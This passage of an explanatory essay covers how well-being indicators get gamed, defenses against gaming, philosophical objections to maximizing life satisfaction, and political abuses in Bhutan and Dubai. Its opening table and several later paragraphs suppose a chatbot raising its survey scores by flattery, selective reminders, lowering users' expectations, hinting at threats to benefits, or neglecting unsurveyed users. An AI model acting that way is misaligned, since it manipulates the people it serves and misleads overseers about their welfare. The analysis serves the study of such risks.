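| Way to raise the score | Has something similar happened? | What the chatbot could do |
|---|---|---|
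| Change the survey's timing or wording | Yes. Gallup's average rose by accident when it dropped its political questions, and hospitals added staff for the measured period | Send the survey just after good news |
| Change who counts or who answers | Yes. Governments redefined unemployment, and hospitals altered waiting lists | Remind contented users to reply, and not the others |
| Lower people's expectations | People adapt by themselves, but a deliberate attempt to raise a score this way is harder to document | Persuade users that a poor job is the best they can get |
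| Flatter or pressure respondents | Flattery, yes, in ChatGPT's 2025 update. Pressure is a suspicion in *Doing Business* | Befriend users, or hint that a low score could affect their benefits |
| Shift harm to what nobody measures | Yes. The eye patients lost their follow-up appointments | Neglect users who are not due for a survey |

Simeon Djankov, who oversaw the 2020 edition of *Doing Business*, believed that Azerbaijan's government had improperly influenced the businesses that supplied data. An internal audit confirmed most of the reforms that the team had credited to the country.

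A ministry that manipulates a survey has to choose one questionnaire and one date for everybody, but a chatbot could choose a different moment and tone for each user. Nobody would have to design this. If the operator keeps retraining the chatbot to repeat whatever precedes high scores, it can learn to flatter users, as ChatGPT did.

Lowering people's expectations is the form of gaming that is hardest to call cheating. An adviser who tells a printer that his trade has vanished, and helps him accept other work, may be acting in his interest. If the claim is false, the printer has given up too early, but he might report the same satisfaction. Frey and Stutzer argue that a rule to maximize happiness doesn't determine how to treat adaptation. Their example is a court awarding damages after a car accident. If it paid for lost happiness, a victim who adapts well would receive less for the same injury.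 Somebody has to decide how to treat adaptation before a system starts maximizing the score.

### Independent surveys and hidden indicators

An independent statistics office could choose the survey's wording, date and sample so that the operator does not control them. The independent patient survey in England revealed a gap of 19 percentage points that did not appear in the hospitals' own records. However, this approach requires a separate survey, and its results may arrive only once a year.

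Frey doubts that any public institution can be fully isolated from politics, and notes that formally independent central banks tended to follow their governments' wishes in the financial crisis. WilmerHale's advice to the World Bank suggests three ways to make interference harder: written procedures, outside audits of the data, and publication of the data so that researchers can repeat the calculations. World Bank staff had found it difficult to object to some late changes because no written rule forbade them. Even an honest office can't prevent respondents from being influenced before the interview. If a chatbot has spent six months flattering or frightening people, the office will accurately record their inflated answers.

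Another defense is to keep the system from knowing exactly what its operators will check. Bevan and Hood propose announcing targets in general terms but withholding some details until afterward. They compare this to speed cameras, whose locations drivers may know without knowing which ones are switched on. They also discuss Harold Shipman, an English family doctor who murdered at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion. A statistical check on deaths, applied to the historical records, would have identified him in 1988, but he would probably have stayed below its threshold if he had known it.

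Keeping an indicator secret makes the system less accountable, because the public can't tell beforehand what its operators will check. Secrecy also becomes less effective with repeated use. If an operator compares twenty versions of a chatbot and keeps the one that does best on the hidden indicator, the operator has optimized for that indicator even though the chatbot never had access to it. The indicator stays useful longer if the operator consults it rarely, and only to reject versions.

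### Dashboards and rival indices

Faking several indicators at once is harder than faking one. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recommend using a "slate of metrics", combining it with people's own accounts, and giving those affected a say. They cite the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and used seven criteria, including quality of work and mentoring.

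Using many indicators does not always prevent gaming. The English star ratings drew on about 50 kinds of target, yet trusts still gamed the ones that mattered most, and one study found no relationship between a hospital's stars and the quality of its adult intensive care. If software weights and combines the indicators on a dashboard, the result is again a single score.

Frey would go further and have trade unions, environmental groups and others publish rival happiness indices, so that no government controlled them all. The best objection, from his earlier paper with Stutzer, is that governments and pressure groups will pick whichever indicator suits them. Rival indices help only if journalists and voters compare them.

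People can report problems that no indicator covers. Much of the evidence of gaming in English hospitals came from inspectors' visits. Bevan and Hood also cite research on nursing homes in the United States and Australia, where inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip from staff. But visits are expensive, and a service run mostly by software has fewer staff to give such tips.

### Weaker optimization and floors

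An operator can also stop the software from searching for the highest score. Thomas and Uminsky describe Jessica Taylor's 2016 proposal for a "quantilizer", which picks at random from, say, the best-scoring 10 percent of a set of ordinary options.

For the 1,000 candidate policies from the previous section, picking the top-scoring policy yields an average true benefit of 2.3 when evaluations have only ordinary errors, while picking at random from the top 100 yields 1.2. If one evaluation in a hundred has a serious fault, the top policy yields no benefit on average, but a random pick from the top 100 still yields about 1.1 because only about ten of those 100 have faulty evaluations.

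The method gives up about half the benefit when the data are good. It also assumes that most of the options are safe, so it would offer little protection if an agent's easiest options were mostly ways of influencing the survey. The risk grows with repeated use. A ministry that made twelve such choices, each with a 10 percent chance of picking a faulty policy, would have a 72 percent chance of picking at least one.

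A floor under an indicator removes the incentive to cheat for those comfortably above it, but not for those near it, as the euro's deficit rule showed. Floors also encourage people to do just enough to meet them. English ambulance trusts had to reach 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within 8 minutes, and they aimed to meet that figure but not exceed it. Critics alleged that some trusts did so by moving depots from the countryside to towns, which left rural patients waiting longer. Medical Xpress' *Strong evidence of 'threshold effect' for NHS 18-week waiting list target* (2023) reports a similar concentration at the limit for a later hospital target.

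Separate floors for rural and urban patients would have made the alleged trick useless, but in a well-being survey each additional group needs its own large sample. If regulators raise a floor whenever managers clear it easily, managers learn to hold back. An economist who studied Soviet factories in the 1950s observed that "a wise director fulfils the plan 105 per cent, but never 125 per cent".

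### Trials and regular revision

Randomized trials separate a system's effect from outside causes such as a recession, but they need very large groups and measure only the effect on survey answers. If a chatbot persuades its users to expect less, their scores rise compared with the control group's, so the chatbot appears to have improved their well-being.

Evaluators can make well-being scores harder to game by also tracking outcomes that don't depend on what users say, such as leaving a job or going into hospital, which Kaiser and Oswald found to be more common after low ratings. If a chatbot's users report higher satisfaction but do these things as often as the control group, evaluators have reason to doubt the higher scores. This check takes years and might miss a small real gain.

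Elected bodies could replace indicators regularly, before people learn to exploit them. But each replacement interrupts the record, so nobody can tell whether lives have improved across the change. The power to revise can also be abused. According to Machen and colleagues, Djankov brought forward a change to the *Doing Business* method after learning it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The team usually consulted countries first and applied such changes in a later edition. Djankov acknowledged ordering the change and said it made the report more accurate.

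A legislature could require any new indicator to take effect only in the following round and the old one to continue alongside it for a while, as New Zealand now requires for its fiscal measures. This makes self-serving changes easier to spot but slows down honest corrections. Even without that delay, an operator that updated its chatbot every week would change it about fifty times between yearly reviews.

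## Should a government aim to maximize well-being?

Even if a statistics office could measure life satisfaction without error and nobody could game the measure, it would be an open question whether a government should try to maximize the total. A group of economists around Richard Layard thinks it should. Their critics include economists and philosophers, most of whom don't object to measuring well-being.

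### The case for a single aim

Layard makes the case for maximizing well-being in a chapter of Besley and Bucelli's *Wellbeing* (2022). One policy may do more for health and another for incomes, so a minister who picks between them has implicitly decided how much each matters. Layard wants ministers to decide this openly, by a single criterion. To find that criterion, he asks why each good thing is good. He says health matters because people feel bad without it, and that wealth and freedom matter for the same reason. He thinks there is no further reason why people's feelings matter, so he concludes that happiness is the end and the other goods are means to it.

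This argument shows that feelings matter for their own sake, but not that only feelings do. Someone could hold that freedom matters both for its own sake and because people are miserable without it.

The case also rests on people rating their own well-being, which is what Layard means by the term, rather than a researcher or civil servant rating it for them. *A Happy Choice* (Frijters, Clark and colleagues, 2019), which Layard co-wrote, counts it as an advantage of life satisfaction that it "takes individuals seriously as political agents". In a review, Anciaes (2022) summarizes the central proposal of Frijters and Krekel's *A Handbook for Wellbeing Policy-Making* (2021) as replacing GDP with well-being as the main measure of a society's progress.

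Frijters and colleagues also ask whether governments could value these benefits in pounds, by working out how much extra income would have raised each person's satisfaction by the same amount. The first problem they raise is the bias towards the rich shown in the example of the billionaire and the pauper. In British data, doubling someone's income adds about 0.14 points to their satisfaction, so a treatment that adds 0.01 points is worth about £760 to a patient earning £15,000 and £3,050 to one earning £60,000. Reporting results by income group doesn't fix this, because misery doesn't follow income closely. A table of income groups would show the benefits of a depression treatment as spread fairly evenly, even though the treatment mainly helps miserable people.

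They list estimates of how much changes in people's lives affect life satisfaction. The last two columns below convert some of these estimates into income, assuming that each doubling of income adds the same number of points.

| Change | Effect on life satisfaction | Income multiple with the same effect, if doubling adds 0.14 points (Britain) | The same, if doubling adds 0.3 points (Swedish lottery winners) |
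|---|---|---|---|
| Good to poor physical health | −1.08 | 210 | 12 |
| Depression to full mental health | +0.71 | 34 | 5 |
| Employment to unemployment | −0.46 | 10 | 3 |
| Partnered to separated | −0.40 | 7 | 2.5 |
| Doubling of fear of crime | −0.30 | 4 | 2 |
| Single to partnered | +0.28 | 4 | 2 |

The 210 figure should not be taken literally. Frijters and colleagues concede that such data seem to understate how much income matters, given how hard people work for it, and that nobody knows why the estimates differ so much. Even with the Swedish figure, a person's income would have to triple to make up for losing a job. A ministry that judged a jobs scheme by wages alone would miss much of the benefit.

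### Contented people in bad conditions

Amartya Sen objects that people adapt to hardship. Those who have been poor or oppressed for years may report being fairly satisfied, like the tenants in bad housing in the first section, so a government that directs money to wherever it raises scores most will tend to neglect them.

Fabian (2021), in *Learning Normative Lessons From Behavioural Public Policy for Well-Being Public Policy*, adds two possible consequences of maximizing well-being. Researchers have found "happy peasants and miserable millionaires", so a budget that maximizes satisfaction could favour the well-off. It may also be cheaper to help people get used to a problem, for example with therapy for their anxiety, than to remove its cause.

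Defenders reply that fortunate people adapt too. Suppose a transfer raises a poor person's satisfaction by 1 point at first and lowers a rich person's by 0.4. If both effects shrink to 30 percent of their initial size, the poor person gains 0.3 and the rich person loses 0.12, so the transfer still raises total satisfaction.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks adaptation removes the case for redistribution, but a weaker answer to Sen. The net gain has shrunk from 0.6 to 0.18, so a rival programme with the same cost and a lasting gain of 0.2 would now rank higher. Defenders accept this when they say that governments should give priority to hardships people can't get used to, such as chronic pain and mental illness. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. According to Besley and Bucelli, Paul Anand, who works in the tradition that Sen founded, finds that the two approaches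 often lead to similar priorities.

An official who had to fund whatever produced the cheapest WELLBYs would neglect the same people as a program would, so the objection is to the rule itself. But an official who consults the scores without having to maximize them can also look up which families live in damp flats and decide to repair the flats even if another project would raise scores more. A program that maximizes the scores would pay for the repairs only if nothing else raised scores more. Fabian's point about therapy is more worrying for software that talks to people, because once a chatbot exists, persuading one more tenant to live with the damp costs almost nothing, while the repairs cost as much as ever.

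### Activity, dignity and anger

Sen doubts that satisfaction scores reveal how people are doing, while the philosopher Martha Nussbaum doubts that satisfaction is the right thing to look for. In *Who Is the Happy Warrior?*, Nussbaum (2008) draws on the tradition of Aristotle and John Stuart Mill to question psychologists who study happiness. In her view, people value their dignity and what they do as well as how they feel about it, and painful emotions can be right for the circumstances. A woman who learns that her employer pays men more for the same work may well become less satisfied with her life, and her anger is justified. If satisfaction were all that mattered, a policy that kept her from finding out would count as an improvement.

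Robert Nozick made a related point in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked, and expected many to refuse it because they want their lives to be real. Defenders of happiness ask whether someone enjoying life in the machine would leave it for solitary confinement in a cell full of rats. Most people presumably wouldn't, which shows that feelings matter a great deal, but not that reality is unimportant when the alternative is an ordinary life.

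A better reply to Nussbaum is that the woman, like the exhausted parent of a newborn, can feel bad and still rate her life an 8, in her case because she is fighting for something. If people include purpose and dignity when they rate their lives, a government that raises the ratings is promoting those things as well. Researchers can test whether people do include them.

### What people choose

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) gave people pairs of imaginary options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 with reasonable hours and about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, and a job paying $140,000 with unusual working hours. Respondents said which option would make them happier and which they would choose.

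Respondents usually chose the option they predicted would make them happier. Frijters and colleagues, who cite the study in support of their case, point out that more than a quarter of respondents chose against their own predicted happiness in only one of 17 scenarios. Students also rated the options on eleven other aspects of life. Their predicted happiness alone explained 38 percent of the variation in their choices, and adding the other aspects raised this to 41 percent.

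Critics can also cite this study, because the mismatches were not random. A sense of purpose, control over one's life, the happiness of one's family and social status all helped to explain what people chose, so a planner who looked only at happiness would tend to provide too little of these. The mismatches were not obviously mistakes either, since UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* reports that even very well-informed and intelligent people don't always put happiness first.

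The small increase from 38 to 41 percent is also weak evidence that satisfaction alone is a safe target. Adding purpose or control explains little more if the happier option usually offers more of them too, as most ordinary options probably do. An official who compares five ordinary policies by their effect on satisfaction will therefore rarely make a serious mistake. Software that searches thousands of options is more likely to find the unusual ones that raise satisfaction but reduce people's control over their lives, for the same reason that the index without privacy, discussed two sections ago, went wrong.

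People also disagree about how much happiness matters. In *Better the devil you know* (2021), Adler, Dolan and colleagues asked 4,000 people in Britain and the United States to choose between being happy and being physically healthy. Happier people were more likely to choose the happy life, and healthier people the healthy one. If a government asked the public how to weigh the two, the answer would partly reflect how happy and healthy its citizens already were.

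A planner who follows people's choices instead of maximizing their satisfaction can also fail to make them as well off as possible. *Welfare and the Act of Choosing* explains why with the example of Norma, who has to divide a sum of money between herself and someone else. She would be delighted if a third party gave her all of it, but she splits it equally because she would feel responsible if she took it all herself. A planner who copied her choice would leave her worse off than one who gave her all the money. Choosing for oneself is a different experience from having someone else choose. This applies equally to officials and programs, and it matters more the more decisions they make for people. What users pick is therefore a better guide for a recommender system when it makes suggestions than when it assigns people to jobs.

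### Rights and the sum

A sum of scores can rise when many people gain a little and a few lose a lot. A government that aims only to maximize the sum should accept such trades, including ones that violate somebody's rights. Suppose a city closes a congregation's place of worship because 200,000 neighbours dislike the noise. If each neighbour gains 0.01 points and each of the 1,000 worshippers loses a full point, the closure raises the sum, because the neighbours gain 2,000 points in total and the worshippers lose 1,000. Giving extra weight to low scores doesn't reliably prevent this, because the worshippers' loss would count for less if they were happier than their neighbours to begin with. Nussbaum's essay *Mill between Aristotle & Bentham* concludes that adding up everyone's interests is a poor way to handle some questions of justice.

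Defenders answer that people would feel less secure in a society that did such things. They conclude that a government seeking the greatest well-being over time would give minorities legal rights and respect them. In their view, legislators create rights to prevent misery, and the only natural right that exists before any law is the right to have one's feelings count equally with everyone else's.

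Counting the insecurity protects the congregation only if the insecurity is large enough, and nobody could measure it. In the example, a loss of just over 0.005 points per neighbour would reverse the result. Detecting an effect of that size would take about 2.5 million people in each group of a trial, many times the population of the city. Defenders of the measure then have to rely on their judgment that rights are good for people, which may be correct but isn't based on the scores.

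A program that calculated only with measured effects would ignore the insecurity and recommend the closure. An official with the same figures would probably be bound by a constitution that forbids it. The program's operators could address this by excluding certain actions whatever their effect on total well-being, much as Berdoz and Wattenhofer's check forbids actions that risk too low a level of welfare. This works for rights that can be stated as prohibitions, such as freedom of worship. It works less well for dignity, and it doesn't protect anyone from harms that the people choosing the exclusions didn't foresee.

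### Who is the advice for?

The economist Robert Sugden objects to the way this question is framed. Advising "the government" to maximize well-being assumes a planner who has the power to rearrange society and wants only what is best for it, but no such planner exists. Frey and Stutzer similarly describe governments as pursuing votes and the benefits of office. Sugden thinks economists should instead address citizens, who have different aims and need to find arrangements that each of them has reason to accept.

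Stutzer adds that people care about how a decision is made as well as the result, so a government that imposed the happiest outcome could undo some of the benefit. He wants research on well-being to help citizens diagnose problems and compare institutions. *Happiness economics as technocracy (2020)*, written in response to Frijters and colleagues, likewise argues for participatory policy that fits its context.

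Frijters and colleagues think it important that citizens "to a reasonable extent" agree that their government is there for their combined well-being. Once citizens have agreed, the researchers would judge policies by their consequences alone. Layard has evidence that voters already agree with him. In European elections since 1974, a country's average life satisfaction predicted the governing parties' share of the vote better than anything else, including the state of the economy. Governments that want to be re-elected therefore have a reason to raise life satisfaction. But a satisfied voter who votes to keep the government hasn't agreed to a rule that maximizes total well-being, and might object to what the rule requires.

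Of the four objections, Sugden's changes most when software makes the decisions. An official who believes in the measure has to persuade ministers, a legislature and eventually voters, so the advice reaches citizens. A program can set benefits by predicted satisfaction without persuading anyone. But software can also give citizens information directly. The French employment service could show job seekers how satisfied people in each occupation say they are and let them decide, which would use the same statistic without a planner.

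### Positions in between

In *Well-Being Policy* (2015), Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius accept that governments may promote well-being but don't think governments may decide what it is. They argue that respect for persons requires a government to promote whatever the people affected see as good for them. That means pleasure for people who care most about pleasure, and excellence for people who want to excel at something. Haybron and Tiberius distinguish these values from preferences and think policy should serve the values. For example, a smoker may want a cigarette but see health, and not smoking, as part of a good life.

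Life satisfaction seems to meet this requirement, since each respondent decides what to count. The Happier Lives Institute's *Life satisfaction theories* argues that it is the only account of well-being on which people decide for themselves what makes their lives go well, but finds it implausible that people do decide this. The institute still ranks charities by WELLBYs, which is consistent if life satisfaction scores are good evidence of well-being but not the same thing. Critics of Haybron and Tiberius similarly argue that if a person's values are only evidence of what is good for that person, a government that relies on those values has already taken a view of what well-being is.

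To follow Haybron and Tiberius, a government would need to know what people value. In *What Do People Want?*, Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues collected over a million choices from 3,358 people about 126 aspects of well-being, and estimated how much people value a point on each aspect relative to the others. Software could in principle learn such weights for every user. But platforms and employment services mostly hold records of clicks and applications. These show what people wanted at the time, the kind of preference Haybron and Tiberius would set aside.

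Another compromise treats well-being as one consideration among several. Paul Dolan proposed judging Covid restrictions by WELLBYs because governments had counted deaths and overlooked much of the harm that lockdowns did to people's lives. In Besley and Bucelli's summary of the exchange, the philosopher Johanna Thoma replied that choosing any single measure settles moral questions on which reasonable people disagree. Some care most about equal satisfaction, others about equal resources or opportunities, and others about whether citizens treat one another as equals. She wants several measures to inform a public debate. Ministers would still have to weigh the measures against each other, as Layard would point out, but they can do so case by case and defend each decision, whereas a program needs the weights in advance. If Thoma is right, software should estimate a policy's effect on each measure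 and leave the ranking of policies to public debate.

A government could also aim to leave as few people as possible below some acceptable level of satisfaction. This would shift spending towards mental health. In the British data that Frijters and colleagues use, a short list of circumstances explains only 19 percent of the differences in life satisfaction between people. Of that explained part, a diagnosis of depression or anxiety accounts for 46 percent and income for 10 percent. With such a floor, a small gain for the many who are content could no longer justify pushing a few people into misery. But it wouldn't help Sen's contented poor, who score above the floor. They need a separate minimum for housing, income or health, which doesn't fall when people lower their hopes.

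## Who gains power from measuring well-being?

Most economists and philosophers who reject well-being as a government's only aim still accept that governments may measure it. Other critics object to the measuring itself, because they think it strengthens whoever does it. Critics on the left worry about employers and welfare offices, and free-market economists worry about politicians and their advisers. In Britain both groups criticised the same programme, which David Cameron's government began when it started asking people about their life satisfaction while cutting public spending.

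### Personal remedies for social problems

According to a review in Times Higher Education, *The Happiness Industry* (2015) by the British sociologist William Davies traces the measurement of well-being back to Jeremy Bentham and presents official well-being statistics and the devices companies use to track moods as products of the same history. Davies worries that employers and governments who learn that people are miserable will try to change the people rather than their jobs, debts and rents.

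In an earlier essay, *The Political Economy of Unhappiness*, Davies described unhappiness as a cost that modern capitalism imposes on itself. His example was the Labour government's programme to expand cognitive behavioural therapy in the English health service, which Layard promoted partly on economic grounds. A 2006 report by a group Layard led put the cost of a course of therapy at £750, about what someone on incapacity benefit cost the state each month. Therapy would therefore pay for itself if the patient worked for one extra month. This is a good argument for funding therapy, but it values recovery by what the Treasury saves.

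The psychologist Edgar Cabanas and the sociologist Eva Illouz make a similar case in *Manufacturing Happy Citizens* (2019), mainly against positive psychology, the study of what makes people flourish. They criticize a popular formula that attributes about 50 percent of happiness to genes, 40 percent to what people choose to do and 10 percent to their circumstances. Someone who believes this formula has reason to work on their attitude before trying to change their circumstances, for example by joining a union.

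The formula doesn't support that conclusion even if the percentages are right. The percentages describe how much each factor contributes to the differences between people in a sample. If everybody in the sample has clean water, water explains none of the differences, yet losing it would make all of them worse off.

Pressure to change oneself can become a requirement. *Democratising Measurement* (Alexandrova and Fabian, 2022) mentions research by Lynne Friedli and Robert Stearn on welfare systems that make therapy a condition of unemployment benefits.

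In *Book Review*, Jules Evans (2015) values the history in Davies's *The Happiness Industry* but argues that workplace wellness programmes are neither as common nor as sinister as Davies suggests. Well-being statistics also support left-wing arguments, since the large and lasting effect of unemployment on life satisfaction is a reason to create jobs.

Whether decision-makers choose personal remedies depends largely on their decision rule. Suppose unpredictable shifts make 100 warehouse workers miserable. A counselling app costs £5,000 and raises their life satisfaction by 0.2 points for a year, or £250 per WELLBY. Fixing the shifts costs £100,000 and raises it by a full point, or £1,000 per WELLBY. An employer with a small budget who ranks the options by cost per WELLBY will buy the app and stop there. But fixing the shifts after buying the app would still add 0.8 points per worker at £1,250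 per WELLBY. That is less than a tenth of the British Treasury's valuation of £13,000, so by that standard both are worth doing. However, the employer pays for the new shifts, while the workers get most of the benefit.

### A licence to intervene

The best-known liberal critique is *Happiness, Economics and Public Policy* (Johns and Ormerod, 2007), published by the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank in London. It responds to Layard, who had used the flat trend in happiness to argue for higher income taxes. He reasoned that if people mostly care about earning more than others, a tax that discourages this competition does them little harm. Johns and Ormerod considered this paternalistic and undemocratic because it lets experts overrule people's own judgment of what is good for them.

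They also attacked the evidence. Many of the long series come from surveys with three possible answers, scored from 1 to 3, and the average in Western countries is around 2.2. A 10 percent rise means adding 0.22, so 22 people in every 100 would have to move up a category. GDP usually grows by 10 percent in about four years, and nobody should expect a fifth of the population to change category in that time. The average also can't rise by more than about 35 percent, even if everybody becomes very happy.

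Johns and Ormerod then compared average happiness with other things that ought to affect it. After inflation, British public spending rose by 60 percent between 1973 and 2004 and American public spending almost doubled, while recorded happiness rose by 2 percent in both countries. American violent crime nearly doubled and then fell most of the way back without any visible effect on happiness. They concluded that these averages are an extremely insensitive measure, since the only alternative they saw was that nothing governments do affects people's lives.

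This argument is strong against steering a country by its average happiness, but weaker against WELLBYs, which analysts should estimate from trials or from surveys that follow the same people over time. Johns and Ormerod themselves call data from such surveys "much more securely grounded" and accept the findings that health, marriage and trust in one's community raise happiness, and that chronic pain lowers it. Deaton's arithmetic for the American recession also showed that a flat average proves little.

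In January 2012 the IEA published a collection of essays, *…and the Pursuit of Happiness*. One chapter, by Daniel Sacks, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers, used happiness surveys to argue that economic growth does make people happier. This is hard to reconcile with Johns and Ormerod's 2007 book, because if national averages are too insensitive to show that growth fails to raise happiness, they are also poor evidence that it succeeds. The New Economics Foundation, which had produced the chart of flat British life satisfaction in that book, replied to the collection in *Wellbeing and the Role of Government* (2012). The reply welcomed the debate and called several of the objections interesting, but strongly disagreed with the conclusions.

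Johns and Ormerod prefer to infer what people want from what they do. Their example is that millions of people shop at Tesco and Sainsbury's while telling pollsters that supermarkets are destroying small shops. They acknowledge that choices are an imperfect guide too, since people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The supermarket example has another weakness, which is that one shopper can't save the corner shop by paying more there, so the same person can sensibly use the supermarket and want the council to protect small shops. Ott's critical review of their book, also titled *Happiness, Economics and Public Policy*, treats choices and stated wishes as two of three ways for politicians to find out what would help citizens. A politician who uses all three can notice when they disagree.

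More radical liberals object to governing by survey. *Happiness and public spending* calls the happiness metric social engineering and predicts that democracy will become a "pollo-cracy", or rule by pollsters. Britain is a fair test, and the prediction has not come true there. The country has published official life satisfaction figures for more than a decade, and they have led to only a Treasury guidance document and very little new intervention. New Zealand's government went further and created a well-being duty, which its successor repealed within six years.

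### Who chose the question?

Critics on both sides suspect that experts are presenting political choices as measurement. Singh and Alexandrova make this case in *Happiness economics as technocracy*, where they reject three assumptions they attribute to Frijters, Layard and their colleagues: that policy should follow the facts about what raises happiness overall, that a central body of experts should run it, and that the only credible critics are people who don't value happiness. The third is wrong, since Haybron and Tiberius want governments to promote well-being but object to letting governments define it.

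Alexandrova and Fabian explain why the choice of a survey question is political. Philosophers call well-being a thick concept because it both describes and evaluates. Someone who says that a child is doing well reports something about the child and also approves of it, so nobody can define the term without taking a view on what a good life is. Researchers can try to avoid this by treating "well-being" as a technical label for whatever their survey measures, they can openly defend their own definition, or they can leave the definition to a political process that includes the people it will affect. Alexandrova and Fabian recommend the last option for research that governments will act on.

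Defenders of life satisfaction answer that their question is already democratic, because respondents judge their lives by whatever matters to them. Alexandrova and Fabian reply that nobody asked the respondents whether this question captures their idea of well-being, whether a numerical scale can express it, or even what their satisfaction depends on. A New Statesman (2022) article on the WELLBY points out the assumption that the answer reflects everything that makes up the quality of someone's life and nothing irrelevant. The 0.6-point effect of Gallup's political questions shows that irrelevant things can change the answer substantially.

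The psychologists Ed Diener and Martin Seligman wrote in 2004 that well-being measures must be "exactly as neutral politically as are economic indicators". But economic indicators are not very neutral. GDP, for example, counts arms spending because the economist Simon Kuznets lost an argument about what a wartime president would need.

The charge of technocracy is only partly fair. Britain's statistics office received about 34,000 responses to a public consultation in 2010 and 2011 before it chose its national indicators, though the Treasury later built its unit on only one of the questions. Alexandrova and Fabian also accept that experts may choose the definition when an effect would appear under any definition. A programme that cures people's depression probably passes that test, but one that makes people more content and less ambitious doesn't.

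### Bhutan's Nepali speakers

A measure can also help a government look benevolent. Johns and Ormerod warned that ethnic cleansing might raise the happiness of people who dislike their neighbours. Bhutan, which introduced Gross National Happiness, lost a large part of an ethnic minority.

The Lhotshampa are Nepali speakers, many of them Hindu, who live mainly in southern Bhutan. In the 1980s the government adopted the One Nation, One People policy, which promoted a uniform religious and cultural identity. It required traditional northern dress and manners in public and took Nepali out of schools. The 1985 Citizenship Act gave citizenship to people who had two Bhutanese parents or who had lived in Bhutan since 1958 or earlier. Others had to prove 15 or 20 years' residence and proficiency in the national language.

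About 100,000 people left Bhutan around 1990, after protests and a crackdown, and most spent many years in refugee camps in Nepal. Refugees and human rights groups describe expulsions, whereas the government maintained that many were illegal immigrants or had left by choice. *BTI 2026 Country Report Bhutan* (2026), by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, uses the phrase "expulsion or flight" and calls the policy towards those who remain in Bhutan discriminatory. It reports that groups working on refugees or human rights can't operate legally there.

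The first national survey for the index came two decades later, so the index didn't cause any of this. But one of its 33 indicators concerns *driglam namzha*, the code of dress and etiquette that the government had enforced in the south as part of the policy. And since only residents answer the survey, it has never included the people who lost their homes.

Despite this history, Tsirang, a southern district with many Nepali speakers, had a slightly higher index than the country as a whole in 2022. That may reflect real improvement, and the state has paid for Hindu temples in recent years. But people who need a security clearance to get a job or a passport may also be careful about what they tell an interviewer. The 2017 census didn't ask about ethnicity or language, so outsiders can't check whether the survey reached the minority in proportion to its size.

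### Dubai's three faces

In 2014 Dubai's government introduced its Happiness Meter. People using a public service, at a counter or online, could rate it by pressing a happy, neutral or unhappy face. The ratings went to a central system that compared departments, and officials reported that around 90 percent were happy. The United Arab Emirates, of which Dubai is part, appointed a minister of state for happiness in 2016.

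A meter like this can show a manager which office has long queues. It doesn't measure how well anyone's life is going, and it offers no way to object to a rule. A labourer can report that the clerk who renewed his visa was polite, but not that the visa ties him to an employer who withholds his wages. Most of Dubai's residents are foreigners without a vote, so choosing a face on a screen may be their only official chance to give an opinion. The United Arab Emirates also punishes criticism. In 2018 a court there sentenced the human rights campaigner Ahmed Mansoor to ten years in prison over his posts on social media. A score of 90 percent happy faces is therefore weak evidence that residents are content, but the government can still advertise it.

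### Measures built with the people measured

Alexandrova and Fabian propose coproduction, in which the people whose well-being is at stake help define and measure it alongside researchers and the staff who run services. Each group knows something the others don't. Someone who has lived in poverty knows what poverty takes away, a researcher knows how to test a scale, and a caseworker knows which questions clients will answer. In *Respecting the subject in wellbeing public policy*, Fabian, Alexandrova and colleagues (2022) contrast the citizen's perspective with that of a "social planner" who maximizes welfare from above.

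They tried it with Turn2us, a British charity for people in financial hardship that wanted to know what "thriving" meant for its clients. The project began with a survey of 1,571 past and present users. A working group of four people who had experienced hardship, five charity staff and three academics then interviewed one another. The four were paid the London living wage. Ten more people with similar experience criticised the draft at a workshop.

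The survey respondents ranked a sense of meaning and freedom from anxiety above overall life satisfaction, and put little weight on being in a good mood. In the interviews, people hardly mentioned pleasure or life satisfaction. They talked about secure housing, someone to take their side, access to the benefits and legal systems, time to think, and freedom from the stigma of unemployment. They said that with these things, a person can find out what suits them. One man who had been unfulfilled as a sales executive discovered painting while staying in a homeless shelter.

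A charity can act on this more easily than on an average of 4.7 out of 10. For example, if clients need someone to take their side, it can train advocates. But the project produced a theory of thriving that the partners had not yet turned into a scale. Only 17 people answered the final survey, which was meant to check whether other users agreed, although they mostly did. The charity also recruited from a list of people interested in such work, and could remove anyone it found dismissive or domineering. This helps meetings run well, but it may exclude the angriest clients. What Works Wellbeing's *Discussing co-production in wellbeing policy and practice* advises starting with a small, diverse group and then checking its conclusions with a large sample, a step this project didn't complete.

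A more serious drawback of local measures is that their results can't be compared. If a debt charity measures access to advocates and a hospice measures freedom from pain, nobody can calculate which of them does more good per pound. Frijters and Layard would see that as giving up the main benefit of the WELLBY. Alexandrova and Fabian would presumably answer that a common unit imposes somebody's idea of well-being on both. A finance ministry dividing money between the two needs some way to compare them, so it will probably keep using the life satisfaction question. The case for local measures is much stronger within a single service.

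### When the measurer also runs the software

A company or ministry whose AI system talks to the same people every week can ask each of them about their well-being and act on each person's answers. In a national survey, the statistics office combines the answers of thousands of people and doesn't follow up with those who report low well-being.

Asking people about their well-being frequently makes individual scores much more informative. With Krueger and Schkade's figures and a standard deviation of 2 points, a single answer has a typical error of about 1.3 points. If errors are independent, averaging 26 fortnightly answers reduces this to 0.25, so a statistic that could describe only groups becomes a reasonably accurate record of one person's year. *Spatialising happiness economics* (Pykett, 2022) describes an emerging "spatial science of emotions" that tracks feelings across cities, and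 urges researchers to turn from subjective to public well-being.

An employer with such records could find the team that a bad manager is making miserable. Kaiser and Oswald found that people who give low ratings are more likely to leave their jobs, so the employer could also work out who is likely to quit and promote someone else. In 2017 *The Australian* reported on a leaked Facebook document, prepared for an advertiser, about detecting when teenagers felt insecure or worthless. Facebook denied offering tools that target people by their emotional state, but nobody outside the company could easily check this.

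The operator can also change what it measures. For a week in 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 users, without telling them, to test whether emotions spread between people. Those who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words themselves. The effect was tiny, but a public statistics office has no comparable way to alter its respondents' mood.

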